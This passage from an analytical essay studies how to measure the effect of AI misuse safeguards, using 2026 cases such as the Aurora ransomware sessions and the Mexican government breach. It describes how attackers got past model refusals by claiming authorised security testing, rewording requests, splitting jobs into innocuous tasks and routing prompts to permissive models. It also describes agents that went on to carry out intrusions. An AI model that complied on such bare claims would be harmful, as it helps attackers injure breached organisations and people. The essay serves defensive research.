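Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform whose developer automated displacement. In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to the platform, which gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where the company offers no service. The developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer regained access within days and changed the platform to route biology prompts to more permissive models. A test of the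 new version failed if a prompt that Claude normally rejects reached Claude.

Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange connected with the original requests, so its block rate on them was perfect. The virus research continued anyway, and Claude later helped edit the written results. Anthropic doesn't report how often the other models complied, so we can't estimate $d$ for this platform.

Interference can also make a safeguard look less useful than it is. After OpenAI passed on a tip about people returning to its platform, Anthropic found an operator mass-producing fake grassroots tweets about Kenyan politics. OpenAI's account monitoring thus reduced misuse at Anthropic. A comparison of the two companies would miss that benefit because it lowers the count at Anthropic, the comparison group.

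### A smear campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a refusal and part of what happened next. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The user's outline had six parts, including negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead.

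The refusal probably did little to hinder the campaign. All five topics in the status report came from the original outline, so the user already had most of the plan before asking for help. OpenAI's investigators found one of the campaign's hashtags online from late October, so any delay lasted at most about two weeks.

It is less clear what replaced ChatGPT. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reports that the campaign likely used Chinese models running on local computers. The evidence in OpenAI's report is indirect. The user's other documents mention teams in the same province experimenting with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and one account labelled four of its five cartoons of Takaichi as AI-generated. But the documents also mention 300 people in that province working on influence operations. Those people could have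 written the posts themselves, in which case human labour replaced ChatGPT.

The campaign also had very little effect on the public. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views by late November, and the campaign's most-viewed picture on the art site Pixiv had 108. OpenAI probably didn't find everything. According to the user's own report, social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

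Whether the safeguard worked therefore depends on which outcome is measured. It stopped the request but not the campaign, and there was little harm for it to prevent. Better text from ChatGPT might not have made the campaign more harmful. In a Russian operation covered by the same report, one prompt produced seven tweets. One of them got over 150,000 views when it was posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers.

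### Ten tries against a 90% refusal rate

Displacement is one response to a refusal, and simply asking again is another. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests of a certain kind, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of ten tries gets through is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

Raising the refusal rate to 95% lowers this to 40%. Keeping it below 5% would take a refusal rate of about 99.5%.

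But one attacker's tries are rarely independent, as with hackerbot-claw's repeated attempts on the same workflow. If $p$ is the chance that a particular request passes on any one try, and $p$ varies from request to request, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - E\big[(1-p)^n\big],$$

where $E$ is the average over all requests. The table shows three cases with the same average pass rate.

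| How requests vary | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request passes 10% of the time | 10% | 65% |
| Half pass 20% of the time, half never pass | 10% | 45% |
| One in ten always passes, the others never do | 10% | 10% |

This kind of variation can only lower the ten-try figure, because repeating a request that never passes doesn't help the attacker. The formula for independent tries therefore gives an upper limit for an attacker who only repeats the same request.

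An attacker who learns from refusals can exceed that limit. If the first try has a 10% chance of success and each refusal raises the next try's chance by five percentage points, the chance of getting through within ten tries is 98%. Anthropic describes a rival AI lab that wanted copies of Claude's internal reasoning to train its own model. The lab searched systematically for weaknesses by sending more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the lab then used those techniques in a much larger operation. The refusal rate in the trial run is a poor guide to how often the later requests succeeded.

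The same report describes an Iranian actor who used free accounts to build spying software and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused 90% of the actor's direct, openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently once the actor split the job into small, ordinary-looking tasks. The actor ended up with a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. In another case, Claude refused to write a report for the Chinese security services on suppressing dissent, but later prompts got it to produce guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

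Almost any share of campaigns could succeed at a given refusal rate per request. If all attackers keep trying until something works, and need ten tries on average, 90% of requests are refused even though every campaign succeeds. With the same refusal rate, only 10% of campaigns succeed if all attackers try once and leave. Researchers should therefore report a safeguard's effect per request and its effect per campaign separately. If the model would always comply without the safeguard, a 90% refusal rate means an effect of 0.90 per request. The effect per campaign is 0.90 if everyone tries once, 0.35 if everyone makes up to ten independent tries, and zero if everyone persists until they succeed.

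### The Aurora sessions

Aurora is a ransomware group that encrypts companies' data and demands payment. In spring 2026, one of its operators used Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the AI coding tool Cursor to work inside other organisations' networks. The operator left a server unsecured, and the security company Gambit analysed the session logs on it. Gambit counted ten target organisations between 8 April and 21 May, according to OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* (2026). Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) reports that a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms were breached.

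Meduza's *Russian-speaking hackers breached seven companies by tricking the AI agent in Cursor*, a summary of the Reuters story, reports hundreds of malicious operations and "several" refusals. The operator got past almost every refusal by convincing the agent that the break-in was part of a test. We can't calculate an exact refusal rate from these figures, but several refusals among hundreds of operations would be a few per cent at most.

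The operator had more trouble with failed commands than with refusals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026) quotes Gambit's finding that most commands failed to reach their goal on the first attempt, after which the operator and the agent refined them. Some of these tasks eventually succeeded, while others never did. Counting every failed command as a success for the safeguards would badly overstate their effect, as with the Nx machines that had expired logins.

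The effect per campaign is also hard to estimate, because the operator usually gave the agent stolen credentials or an existing route into the network. The operator would still have had that access if the agent had refused every request. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1661* (2026), independent reporting could not establish how much the AI helped with each breach, or whether every breach led to theft or extortion.

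The choice of outcome matters here too. UV Cyber's *Threat Advisory* cites a second security company, CloudSEK, which reported that Aurora went after more than twenty organisations between April and July. The group gained domain-level access at 17 of them, which usually means control over a company's user accounts and computers. Only four of the victims had appeared on the group's extortion site.

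### One attacker with Claude and Codex

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026) describes an attacker who installed Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex on a hijacked server. The server's owner passed the files to the researchers, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions and found evidence of breaches at 14 or more companies. Across those sessions, the software recorded nine policy violations for Claude, running Opus 4.5, and one for Codex. After a violation, the attacker reworded the request more mildly and insisted again that the work was an authorised security exercise. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) repeats the researchers' observation that the attacker often gave only vague instructions and let Claude work out the details.

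Ten violations in 1,000 sessions looks like a refusal rate of 1%, but it isn't one, for two reasons:

- A policy violation and a refusal are different events. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that Codex declined several requests, including one to scan live targets without authorisation and one to print a secret key. That is more refusals than the single violation in its log.
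- The denominator is uncertain. The attacker had copied the whole Claude installation from a web developer, including the developer's own sessions on harmless projects. OALABS Research gives "more than 1,000" both for all the sessions it collected and for the attacker's sessions, so the total may include some of the developer's.

A thousand sessions from one person also contain much less information about attackers in general than a thousand sessions from different people. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two sessions by the same attacker, $m$ sessions are worth about

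$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $m = 1{,}000$ and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten. This attacker and Aurora's operator were both careless enough to expose their logs, so neither is likely to be typical.

The two tools are hard to compare, even though the same attacker used both, because the attacker decided which tool got which job. On the Nx machines, by contrast, the malware ran every tool with the same request. VPNCentral reports that Claude did most of the intrusion work, while Codex mainly handled market research, report review and troubleshooting.

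In an invented example, an attacker sends the same ten intrusive requests to two tools. The lax tool refuses two and the strict tool refuses eight. The attacker then sends another 200 intrusive requests to the lax tool, which refuses 40. The attacker uses the strict tool for 200 harmless office tasks, and it refuses none. Over the whole log, the lax tool has refused 42 of 210 requests (20%) and the strict tool 8 of 210 (4%). The strict tool appears to refuse a fifth as often because its early refusals led the attacker to send the remaining intrusive requests to the lax tool.

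Using only the first ten requests would avoid the problem, because the attacker sent those to both tools before reacting to either. The OALABS logs may contain similar pairs, in which the attacker gave both agents the same task, but probably only a few, because the attacker used the agents so differently. An attacker who already knows the tools from earlier campaigns may never send the same task to both.

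### Moving to an older or weaker model

Claude Opus 4.5 and the Codex model in these logs were at least one generation behind the best available, and OALABS Research thinks this may have made them more willing to help. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the newest either when Aurora's operator used it. The ambient-code project was already running Sonnet 4.6 weeks earlier, when hackerbot-claw attacked it. Neither set of logs shows why the attackers used these models. They may have wanted weaker safeguards, but an older model can also be cheaper or be the one that came with a stolen account, and the OALABS attacker was using stolen access to Claude.

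The security group Cisco Talos collected prompt logs from attackers' computers. Its *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes someone who switched from a model that refused a task to an uncensored version, which completed it without refusing.

Blocking attackers on stronger models can still reduce harm if they move to a weaker one. Anthropic reports that a researcher in a country it doesn't serve spent weeks using its models to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Its classifiers block such work on its stronger models, and all of the exchanges took place on two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and that a more capable model would have given substantially more. The company is judging its own safeguards, but its estimate is plausible because neither model can do expert-level biology.

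The benefit of blocking a strong model therefore depends on the attacker's next best option. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of success with the strongest model, 25% with a weaker one that doesn't refuse, and 20% with no AI. A perfect safeguard on the strongest model lowers the chance of success by 15 percentage points. Extending the safeguard to the weaker model would lower the chance by another 5 points. If an equally capable model is available without safeguards, blocking the strongest model has no benefit.

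This also affects how to read incident counts for different models. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable model families, and in that case an AI lab copied Claude's outputs. The low count may be partly because the safeguards on those models work and partly because Anthropic doesn't offer Mythos 5 to the general public. But some of the attackers those safeguards stopped will have used Sonnet or Haiku instead and been counted there. The gap between the counts then includes these attackers twice, as in the comparison of providers A and B.

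### What delay and exposure are worth

Safeguards can slow down attackers who persist, even if the cases so far may make them look nearly useless. Each new try takes time and effort and increases the risk of getting caught. If tries are independent and the refusal rate is $r$, an attacker needs $1/(1-r)$ tries on average for one success. At five minutes per try, one success takes an average of 50 minutes with a refusal rate of 90%, more than eight hours with 99%, and about 83 hours with 99.9%. A ransomware group hoping for a large payment will readily spend eight hours, but someone who wants to send a cruel fake picture to a classmate probably won't. The same safeguard can therefore prevent a lot of casual misuse but almost no organised crime.

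Talos' logs include one attacker for whom refusals did create extra work. This person wanted software for flooding websites with traffic and appeared to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model built the basic tool after some questions, then began refusing requests as the real purpose became clear. According to Cisco Talos, the attacker then had to persuade the model again for every repair. The refusals came too late to stop the tool from being built, but they made it harder to improve, and the attacker couldn't program well enough to manage without the model.

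In most of the logs, though, the safeguards caused little delay, because attackers could get past them by adding a sentence. Talos found that attackers usually needed only a simple claim that they had permission, and the attackers in the Aurora and OALABS logs relied on much the same claim.

Aurora's case allows a rough estimate of how much a real delay would help. According to Meduza, Gambit thinks that Cursor's help let the group complete its break-ins "30, 40, 50% faster". If this means that each break-in took 30% to 50% less time, the operator could have breached only four or five companies without AI in the six weeks in which it breached seven. A safeguard that refused everything would then have spared two or three companies in that period. This estimate assumes that the break-ins happened one after another, that time was the only limit, and that the operator would not have switched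 to another model. Gambit's percentages are also a guess. The spared companies may only have gained time, since the operator could have attacked them in June, but the delay would still help if they used it to fix the weakness.

Exposure may matter more than delay, because every extra try gives the provider another chance to notice. Suppose again that a model refuses 90% of independent tries, and that after each refusal there is a 20% chance that the provider bans the attacker for good. The chance of success within ten tries falls from 65% to

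$$0.1\times\frac{1-0.72^{10}}{1-0.72}\approx 0.34,$$

where $0.72 = 0.9 \times 0.8$ is the chance that a try fails and the attacker can still continue. The ban roughly halves the success rate without making the model any better at refusing.

That only works if the ban lasts. Anthropic describes a producer of fake news in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts. It also attributes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba. When Anthropic banned the pool, the traffic quickly moved to another one. For attackers like these, the number of banned accounts mostly measures how easily they can get new ones.

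Exposure can also help people other than the provider. The blocked chikungunya request led Anthropic to the platform behind it, and Anthropic then warned other AI companies and governments. The platform came back, but Anthropic might not have learned about it if the model had answered the request.

To measure delay, a researcher could record the time from an attacker's first refused request to their first success. But when an attacker disappears after a refusal, the provider can't tell whether they gave up or went elsewhere. Standard statistical methods for subjects who drop out of a study usually assume that dropping out is unrelated to what would have happened next, which is hard to believe when the refusal is the reason for leaving. Reporting a range is safer. If 100 campaigns would all have succeeded without the safeguard, and 40 still succeed while 60 disappear after a refusal, the safeguard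 stopped between 0 and 60 of them. The campaign against Takaichi would have looked like one of these disappearances if the user had not come back to have the status report polished.

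## Underreporting: incidents that happened but are missing from the record

Providers can also miss attackers who succeed. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government networks and copy tax, voter and civil records. The breach became public through an outside security company, Gambit, which later analysed the Aurora logs. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit was trying new ways to observe hackers online when it found publicly accessible material from the attack, including long conversations with Claude.

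### Conflicting accounts of one breach

Gambit's logs contain 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that Claude Code then executed, over 34 sessions. According to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which summarises Gambit's technical report, Claude initially refused to help attack the federal tax authority, but about 40 minutes later the attacker was running commands on one of the authority's servers. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* quotes Gambit's finding that Claude kept refusing or resisting some requests throughout the campaign. The attacker's software also sent data from 305 of the tax authority's servers to GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports that helped the attacker decide what to do next.

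Anthropic confirmed that the attacker had kept probing Claude until its safeguards failed, and said it had banned the accounts. OpenAI said it had identified attempts by the same attacker to break its rules, that its tools had refused them, and that it had also banned the accounts. OpenAI's statement and Gambit's logs may both be accurate, because the statement covers only the attempts OpenAI identified. A request to summarise a server's settings looks like ordinary administration, so OpenAI may never have flagged most of what GPT-4.1 did.

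The victims' accounts conflict with Gambit's more directly. Gambit lists the national electoral institute, the state of Jalisco, and the tax authority among the nine victims. But the electoral institute said it had found no breach, Jalisco said only federal networks were affected, and SC Media reports that the tax authority denied a breach. SOCRadar's table of stolen data includes 195 million taxpayer records, 13,800 voter card records from the electoral institute, and the records of 17,000 domestic violence victims from Jalisco.

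A researcher who had only one of these accounts would record a different outcome in each case:

| Account | Claude | OpenAI's models | Government agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambit's logs | Complied after some refusals | Complied | Nine breached |
| Anthropic's statement | Complied after some refusals | Not covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI's statement | Not covered | Refused | Not covered |
| The three agencies' statements | Not covered | Not covered | None of the three breached |

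In Gambit's logs, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards failed, but the two companies' statements alone would suggest that only Anthropic's did. The two models can't be compared fairly, because they did different jobs. The same was true of Claude and Codex in the OALABS logs.

Gambit's account is probably the most reliable on what the models did, since it comes from the conversations. It is less certain about the victims. An organisation can honestly report that it found no breach because it failed to notice one, and a government has reasons to deny an embarrassing theft. But Gambit also had a reason to make the breach sound large, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published. Its count of victims also changed. In March, *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) gave the count as ten agencies and a financial institution,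 while the April report lists nine organisations. Removing the three that deny a breach leaves six, so the number of successful break-ins could be from six to eleven.

A second company, Dragos, examined more than 350 of the recovered files for *AI in the Breach*, its report on Monterrey's water utility, one of the nine victims. The report confirms that the attacker seriously compromised the utility's office network. Claude identified a possible route from there to the systems that control water and drainage and tried a large number of passwords, but none worked, so the attack did not reach the water supply.

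Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but its cyber cases don't include the breach, so anyone relying on Anthropic's own case studies wouldn't count it. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report wasn't meant to be a complete list.

### How reporting can reverse a comparison

Let $N$ be the true number of successful attacks on a lab's models, and $q$ the reporting probability, the chance that an incident of this kind enters the record. The record will then contain about $O = Nq$ incidents. Comparing labs A and B gives

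$$\frac{O_A}{O_B}=\frac{N_A}{N_B}\times\frac{q_A}{q_B}.$$

The observed ratio of incidents between two labs equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their reporting probabilities. Suppose attackers succeed 200 times against lab A's models and 400 times against lab B's, and half of A's incidents but only a tenth of B's become public. The record then contains 100 incidents for A and 40 for B, so lab B appears 2.5 times as safe even though it had twice as many successful attacks.

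The error arises because the share of incidents that become public differs between the labs. If a tenth became public at both, the record would contain 20 from A and 40 from B, and the ratio would be correct. Knowing the number of attempts doesn't fix the error. If each lab faced 1,000 attempts, the true success rates would be 20% for A and 40% for B, but the recorded rates would be 10% and 4%. More data doesn't fix it either. With ten times as many incidents, the record would contain 1,000 from A and 400 from B, and the confidence interval would be narrower but still centred on the wrong ratio.

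A fivefold difference in reporting is plausible because an incident becomes public only if somebody notices it, finds out which model the attacker used, and publishes. If each of these steps happens half the time for incidents involving A and 80% of the time for those involving B, the reporting probabilities are $0.5^3 \approx 0.13$ and $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$, so modest differences at each step produce a fourfold difference overall.

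Developers may have no record of incidents involving open-weight models, because users can run their own copies. El Punto Crítico's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) describes a campaign, made public by the security company Straiker, against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. According to Straiker, the group behind the campaign used Claude and Grok together with Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi is available as an open-weight model, so if the group ran its own copy, Moonshot would have no logs. A count based on developers' reports would then include Claude's part in the campaign but miss Kimi's.

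An analyst who can't measure $q$ may still be able to bound it. In the example, suppose the analyst knows only that each lab's reporting probability lies between 10% and 50%. Lab A's true number of successful attacks could then be anywhere from half of B's ($2.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$) to 12.5 times B's ($2.5 \times 5 = 12.5$).

### Assuming the best and the worst about missing cases

When the number of missing cases is known but their outcomes are not, an analyst can bound the success rate by calculating it twice, first as if every missing attempt had failed and then as if every one had succeeded. Srivastava and Sah suggest using such bounds, which the economist Charles Manski developed, in studies of AI incidents.

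Take GitGuardian's count from the Nx attack, 95 successes on 366 systems, and suppose that another 366 systems left no record. The success rate across all 732 lies between

$$\frac{95+0}{732}\approx 13\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{95+366}{732}\approx 63\%.$$

This range is 50 percentage points wide because 50% of cases are missing, so more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow it. It doesn't include sampling error.

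These bounds are usually too wide to show which of two labs has the higher true attack success rate. If half the cases are missing at each lab, the ranges always overlap or touch. Even if every known attack on one lab succeeded and every known attack on the other failed, the ranges would be 50% to 100% and 0% to 50%. If a fifth of cases are missing at each lab, the known success rates must differ by more than 25 percentage points for the ranges to separate. If a tenth are missing, they must differ by more than about 11 points.

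Further assumptions can narrow the range. If the missing Nx systems had between half and twice the known success rate of 26%, the overall rate would lie between 19% and 39%. This is far more useful than 13% to 63%, but it depends on an assumption that nobody can check against the missing systems. The calculation also requires knowing how many systems are missing, in this case 366, and for most kinds of AI misuse no such number exists.

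### Estimating the number of missing incidents from two lists

Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch more and see what share carry the mark. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of incidents. Suppose one list has 120 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear on both. The first list contains half of the second list's incidents, so it presumably contains half of all incidents, and the estimated total is

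$$\hat N=\frac{120\times 80}{40}=240.$$

The two lists together contain 160 different incidents, so about 80 are missing from both. An analyst could estimate the total for each lab this way and compare those estimates instead of the raw counts.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. AI incident lists violate this assumption because they draw on much of the same news coverage. Suppose 500 incidents occurred, but only 240 reached the press. The first list includes half of those 240 (120), and the second includes a third (80). If the two selections are independent, 40 incidents appear on both lists. The method then estimates a total of 240, which is the number that reached the press, and it would give the same estimate if 5,000 incidents had occurred and 240 had reached the press.

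The records of the Mexican breach all trace back to Gambit Security's discovery of the attacker's material. The AI Incident Database's entry includes Gambit's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026). The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports about AI incidents, added the breach after the press covered Gambit's findings. Dragos worked on files that Gambit had recovered. Without Gambit's discovery, the breach might be missing from all of these records, so its presence in several of them is weak evidence about how many other breaches they miss.

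The analyst also has to decide which entries refer to the same incident. The OECD entered this campaign twice. *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* covers the whole campaign, while *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) treats the attack in Monterrey as a separate incident. If 20 of the 120 entries on the first list were repeats like this, and none of the repeats counted towards the overlap, the estimated total should have been 200 instead of 240.

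Two different incidents can also look like one. In late January 2026, while the attacker using Claude Code was still active, a group called Chronus leaked 2.3 terabytes of data from Mexican institutions. TV Azteca (2026) names the federal tax authority among those affected. An analyst who matched entries by victim and month could easily merge the two cases. Ten false matches would raise the overlap from 40 to 50 and lower the estimate from 240 to 192. Ten missed matches would lower the overlap to 30 and raise the estimate to 320.

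Published datasets often lack the information about overlap between lists that the method requires. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, gathered 1,331 incidents that affected children: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC collection and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates, which makes sense for studying kinds of harm, but the remaining counts can't show how many incidents appeared on two lists. The gap between 1,143 and 47 may also partly depend on which copy of each duplicate they kept.

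A better pair of lists would be the accounts a lab flags on its own and the attackers that outside companies identify by finding their exposed servers. If outsiders find 20 attackers who used a lab's models, and the lab had already flagged five of them, it appears to detect about a quarter of such attackers. If it flagged 300 in total, there were probably about 1,200. This works only if the lab records what it knew before the outsiders contacted it. In the Mexican case, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's statement makes clear whether the company had flagged the accounts before hearing from Gambit. The estimate would be too low if careless attackers are easier for both sides to find.

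### Correcting counts as epidemiologists do

Health agencies rarely know how many people have a disease, so they adjust the reported cases for known distortions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI incidents. It treats each incident count as a product of how often a system causes harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely an incident is to be noticed and reported. It then makes three corrections.

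The first correction is for reporting delay. If 40% of the incidents that eventually enter a database usually do so within three months, and it contains 20 incidents from the past three months, the corrected count is $20/0.4=50$. Anyone who counted January's incidents at the end of that month would have missed the Mexican breach, which became public on 25 February. This correction can't account for incidents that never enter the database.

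The second correction divides the count by a measure of use. For example, a lab with 40 incidents and 10 million users has a higher rate (four per million) than a lab with 100 incidents and 50 million users (two per million). For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues use miles driven. For deepfakes, they use the popularity of eight open-source tools, measured by GitHub stars, with each star losing half its weight after two years. Stars are a weak substitute for the number of fakes people make, because a commercial app can spread without adding any. Jiao and colleagues describe a case in which pupils in Spain used a commercial app to create nude images of classmates.

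The third correction is for media attention, which Abraham and colleagues measure through Google searches for "deepfake". They remove the part of the incident count that rises and falls with those searches. But people also search more when deepfakes harm more people, so the correction may remove some of the real increase. After all the adjustments, they place the lasting rise in deepfake incidents in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The result holds under several changes to the model's settings, but every version uses the same GitHub stars and Google searches, so these checks can't show whether either is a good measure.

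Underreporting can be tested for self-driving cars, because companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on the media. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months to account for delay raised it to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

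They also sorted each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents to rare and well-controlled ones. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.153-0.097}{1-0.097}\approx 0.06.$$

Part of the mismatch arises because the database also includes some crashes outside California and others involving Teslas under human supervision, rather than from underreporting. The weak agreement is still a serious warning, because self-driving cars are easier to track than AI misuse. The cars are visible, belong to a few known companies and leave wreckage when they crash.

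Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per million miles fell, and they conclude that growing use kept the count from falling. But the decline in the rate was not statistically significant ($p=0.274$), so the data are also compatible with no change. They recommend having the counts interpreted by experts who know how companies deploy a technology, because the statistical model alone could not recover the pattern in the mandatory reports. An expert panel might well do better, although in their example the experts mainly identified when companies started or stopped operating, which is easier than judging whether a safeguard works.

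### When better monitoring finds more misuse

Underreporting is hardest to correct for when the safeguard itself changes how likely an incident is to be reported. Account monitoring does this by design. After a tip from the research group INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, Anthropic removed an account that produced Russian propaganda for the Central African Republic. It then built automated detection for similar operations. If Anthropic finds more of them next year, the operations may have become more common, or Anthropic's detection may have improved.

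In this invented example, a provider improves its monitoring, which detects more campaigns and deters some attackers. Outside security companies still find 5% of campaigns.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actual misuse campaigns | 1,000 | 700 |
| Found by the provider | 100 (10%) | 420 (60%) |
| Found by outsiders | 50 (5%) | 35 (5%) |
| Found by both | 5 | 21 |

Suppose misuse falls by 30%, but each incident becomes six times as likely to be reported. The provider's count would more than quadruple, because the observed ratio is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of reporting probabilities (0.7 × 6 = 4.2). A journalist who saw only the provider's figures would probably write that misuse had risen sharply.

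Worst-case bounds remain valid here because they require no assumptions about why cases are missing, but they aren't informative. The provider's list shows that there were at least 100 campaigns before and at least 420 after, but it sets no upper limit on either number.

The public-health corrections don't help much. If the provider has 10 million users in both periods, dividing by users turns 100 and 420 into 10 and 42 per million, with the same misleading ratio. Adjusting for media attention doesn't remove the effect of a change in the provider's own detection. Correcting for delay can make the estimate worse. If the provider used to find 40% of its eventual cases within a month and now finds 80%, an analyst who still divides the first month's count by 0.4 will get twice the correct total.

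Capture-recapture can work if the analyst applies it separately to each period and the outside list is independent of the provider's. It gives $100\times 50/5=1{,}000$ campaigns before and $420\times 35/21=700$ after, which are the true numbers. If the outsiders' reach is constant, their list alone shows the relative change, since 35 is 30% less than 50. But the estimated totals are very imprecise when the overlap is small. With only five campaigns on both lists, the estimate of 1,000 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 460 to 3,000.

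Independence would also fail if outsiders told the provider about attackers before it had a chance to find them. Each tip would put a campaign on both lists and lower the estimated total. Companies should keep sharing such tips, but an analyst needs to know who found each campaign first.

The provider could also keep its old detection system running alongside the new one. The old system would find 100 campaigns before the change and 70 after it, correctly showing the 30% fall. If the provider has kept the earlier traffic, it could also run the new system on that traffic and find 600 campaigns. Comparing those 600 with the 420 the new system finds after the change gives the same answer and uses far more cases. Both comparisons assume that each system catches the same share of campaigns in both periods. If attackers learned to avoid the old system, its count would fall even if misuse had not,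 so comparing its counts is most reliable soon after the change.

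## Survivorship bias: records that exist only because an attack went a certain way

The chance that an attack is recorded can also depend on how it turned out. Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only the cases that passed such a filter. In the best-known example, the statistician Abraham Wald studied damage to American bombers during the Second World War. The planes that came back had few bullet holes around the engines because planes hit there had mostly crashed, which was a reason to protect the engines. Wald could estimate how dangerous a hit on each part was because the military knew how many planes it had lost. Researchers studying attacks on AI systems rarely know how many cases are missing.

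### What each kind of record leaves out

Public databases over-represent attacks that succeeded, while developers' reports over-represent attacks that the developer caught. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on a deployment and 300 (30%) succeed. A public database records one in ten of the successes, because victims complain and journalists investigate, but only one in a hundred of the failures. It therefore contains 30 successes and 7 failures, a success rate of 81%. The developer's monitoring flags 60% of the failed attempts, because a refusal is a warning sign, but only 10% of the successful ones, which looked like ordinary work. The developer's report covers 420 failures and 30 successes, a success rate of 7%. OpenAI's statement on the Mexican breach probably has the same bias as this developer's report.

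Leaked logs, such as Aurora's, come from careless attackers. If these attackers are also less skilled, their logs make safeguards look more effective than they are against a typical criminal. But attackers who give up after a few refusals don't leave a server full of stolen data for a security company to find, so the logs miss cases where safeguards worked, which makes safeguards look less effective. It's unclear which bias is larger.

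The hackerbot-claw attacker was unusual in publishing a log on purpose. Cohen describes a public scoreboard that the attacker's software updated after each attempt. Most attackers have no reason to publicize their activity, especially their failed attempts.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, September 2026) shows how strongly these filters can affect a count. It catalogues publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, such as hijacked assistants and coding tools that deleted a company's data. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. For each record, they included a supporting quotation and noted whether the event harmed a real person or organisation.

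| How the event became public | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Real harm occurred in 38% of the records, but this figure depends mostly on how many vulnerability reports and demonstrations researchers published. Without those records it would be 89%, and with twice as many of them it would be 24%, even though the agents would be equally dangerous in all three cases.

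The registry is also weak evidence of how well human approval works as a safeguard. Among generative AI systems that took the harmful action themselves, 2 of 25 records (8%) involved real harm when a person had to approve the agent's actions, compared with 32 of 59 (54%) when the agent was fully autonomous. But 23 of the 25 approval records are vulnerability reports or demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group the same mix of the four kinds of event, using the full catalogue, the shares were 41% with approval and 45% for fully autonomous agents. Even after this adjustment, the 41% depends heavily on a handful of records. And if a user saw a suspicious request and clicked "no", the event probably never became public.

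Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts can't be used to estimate how well controls work, because people seldom report when a control works. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how any control performed. The registry also counts a whole campaign as one record, so an attack like the one on Nx would appear once, without the differences between machines that make it useful. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected, but they don't use the registry to claim that any product works.

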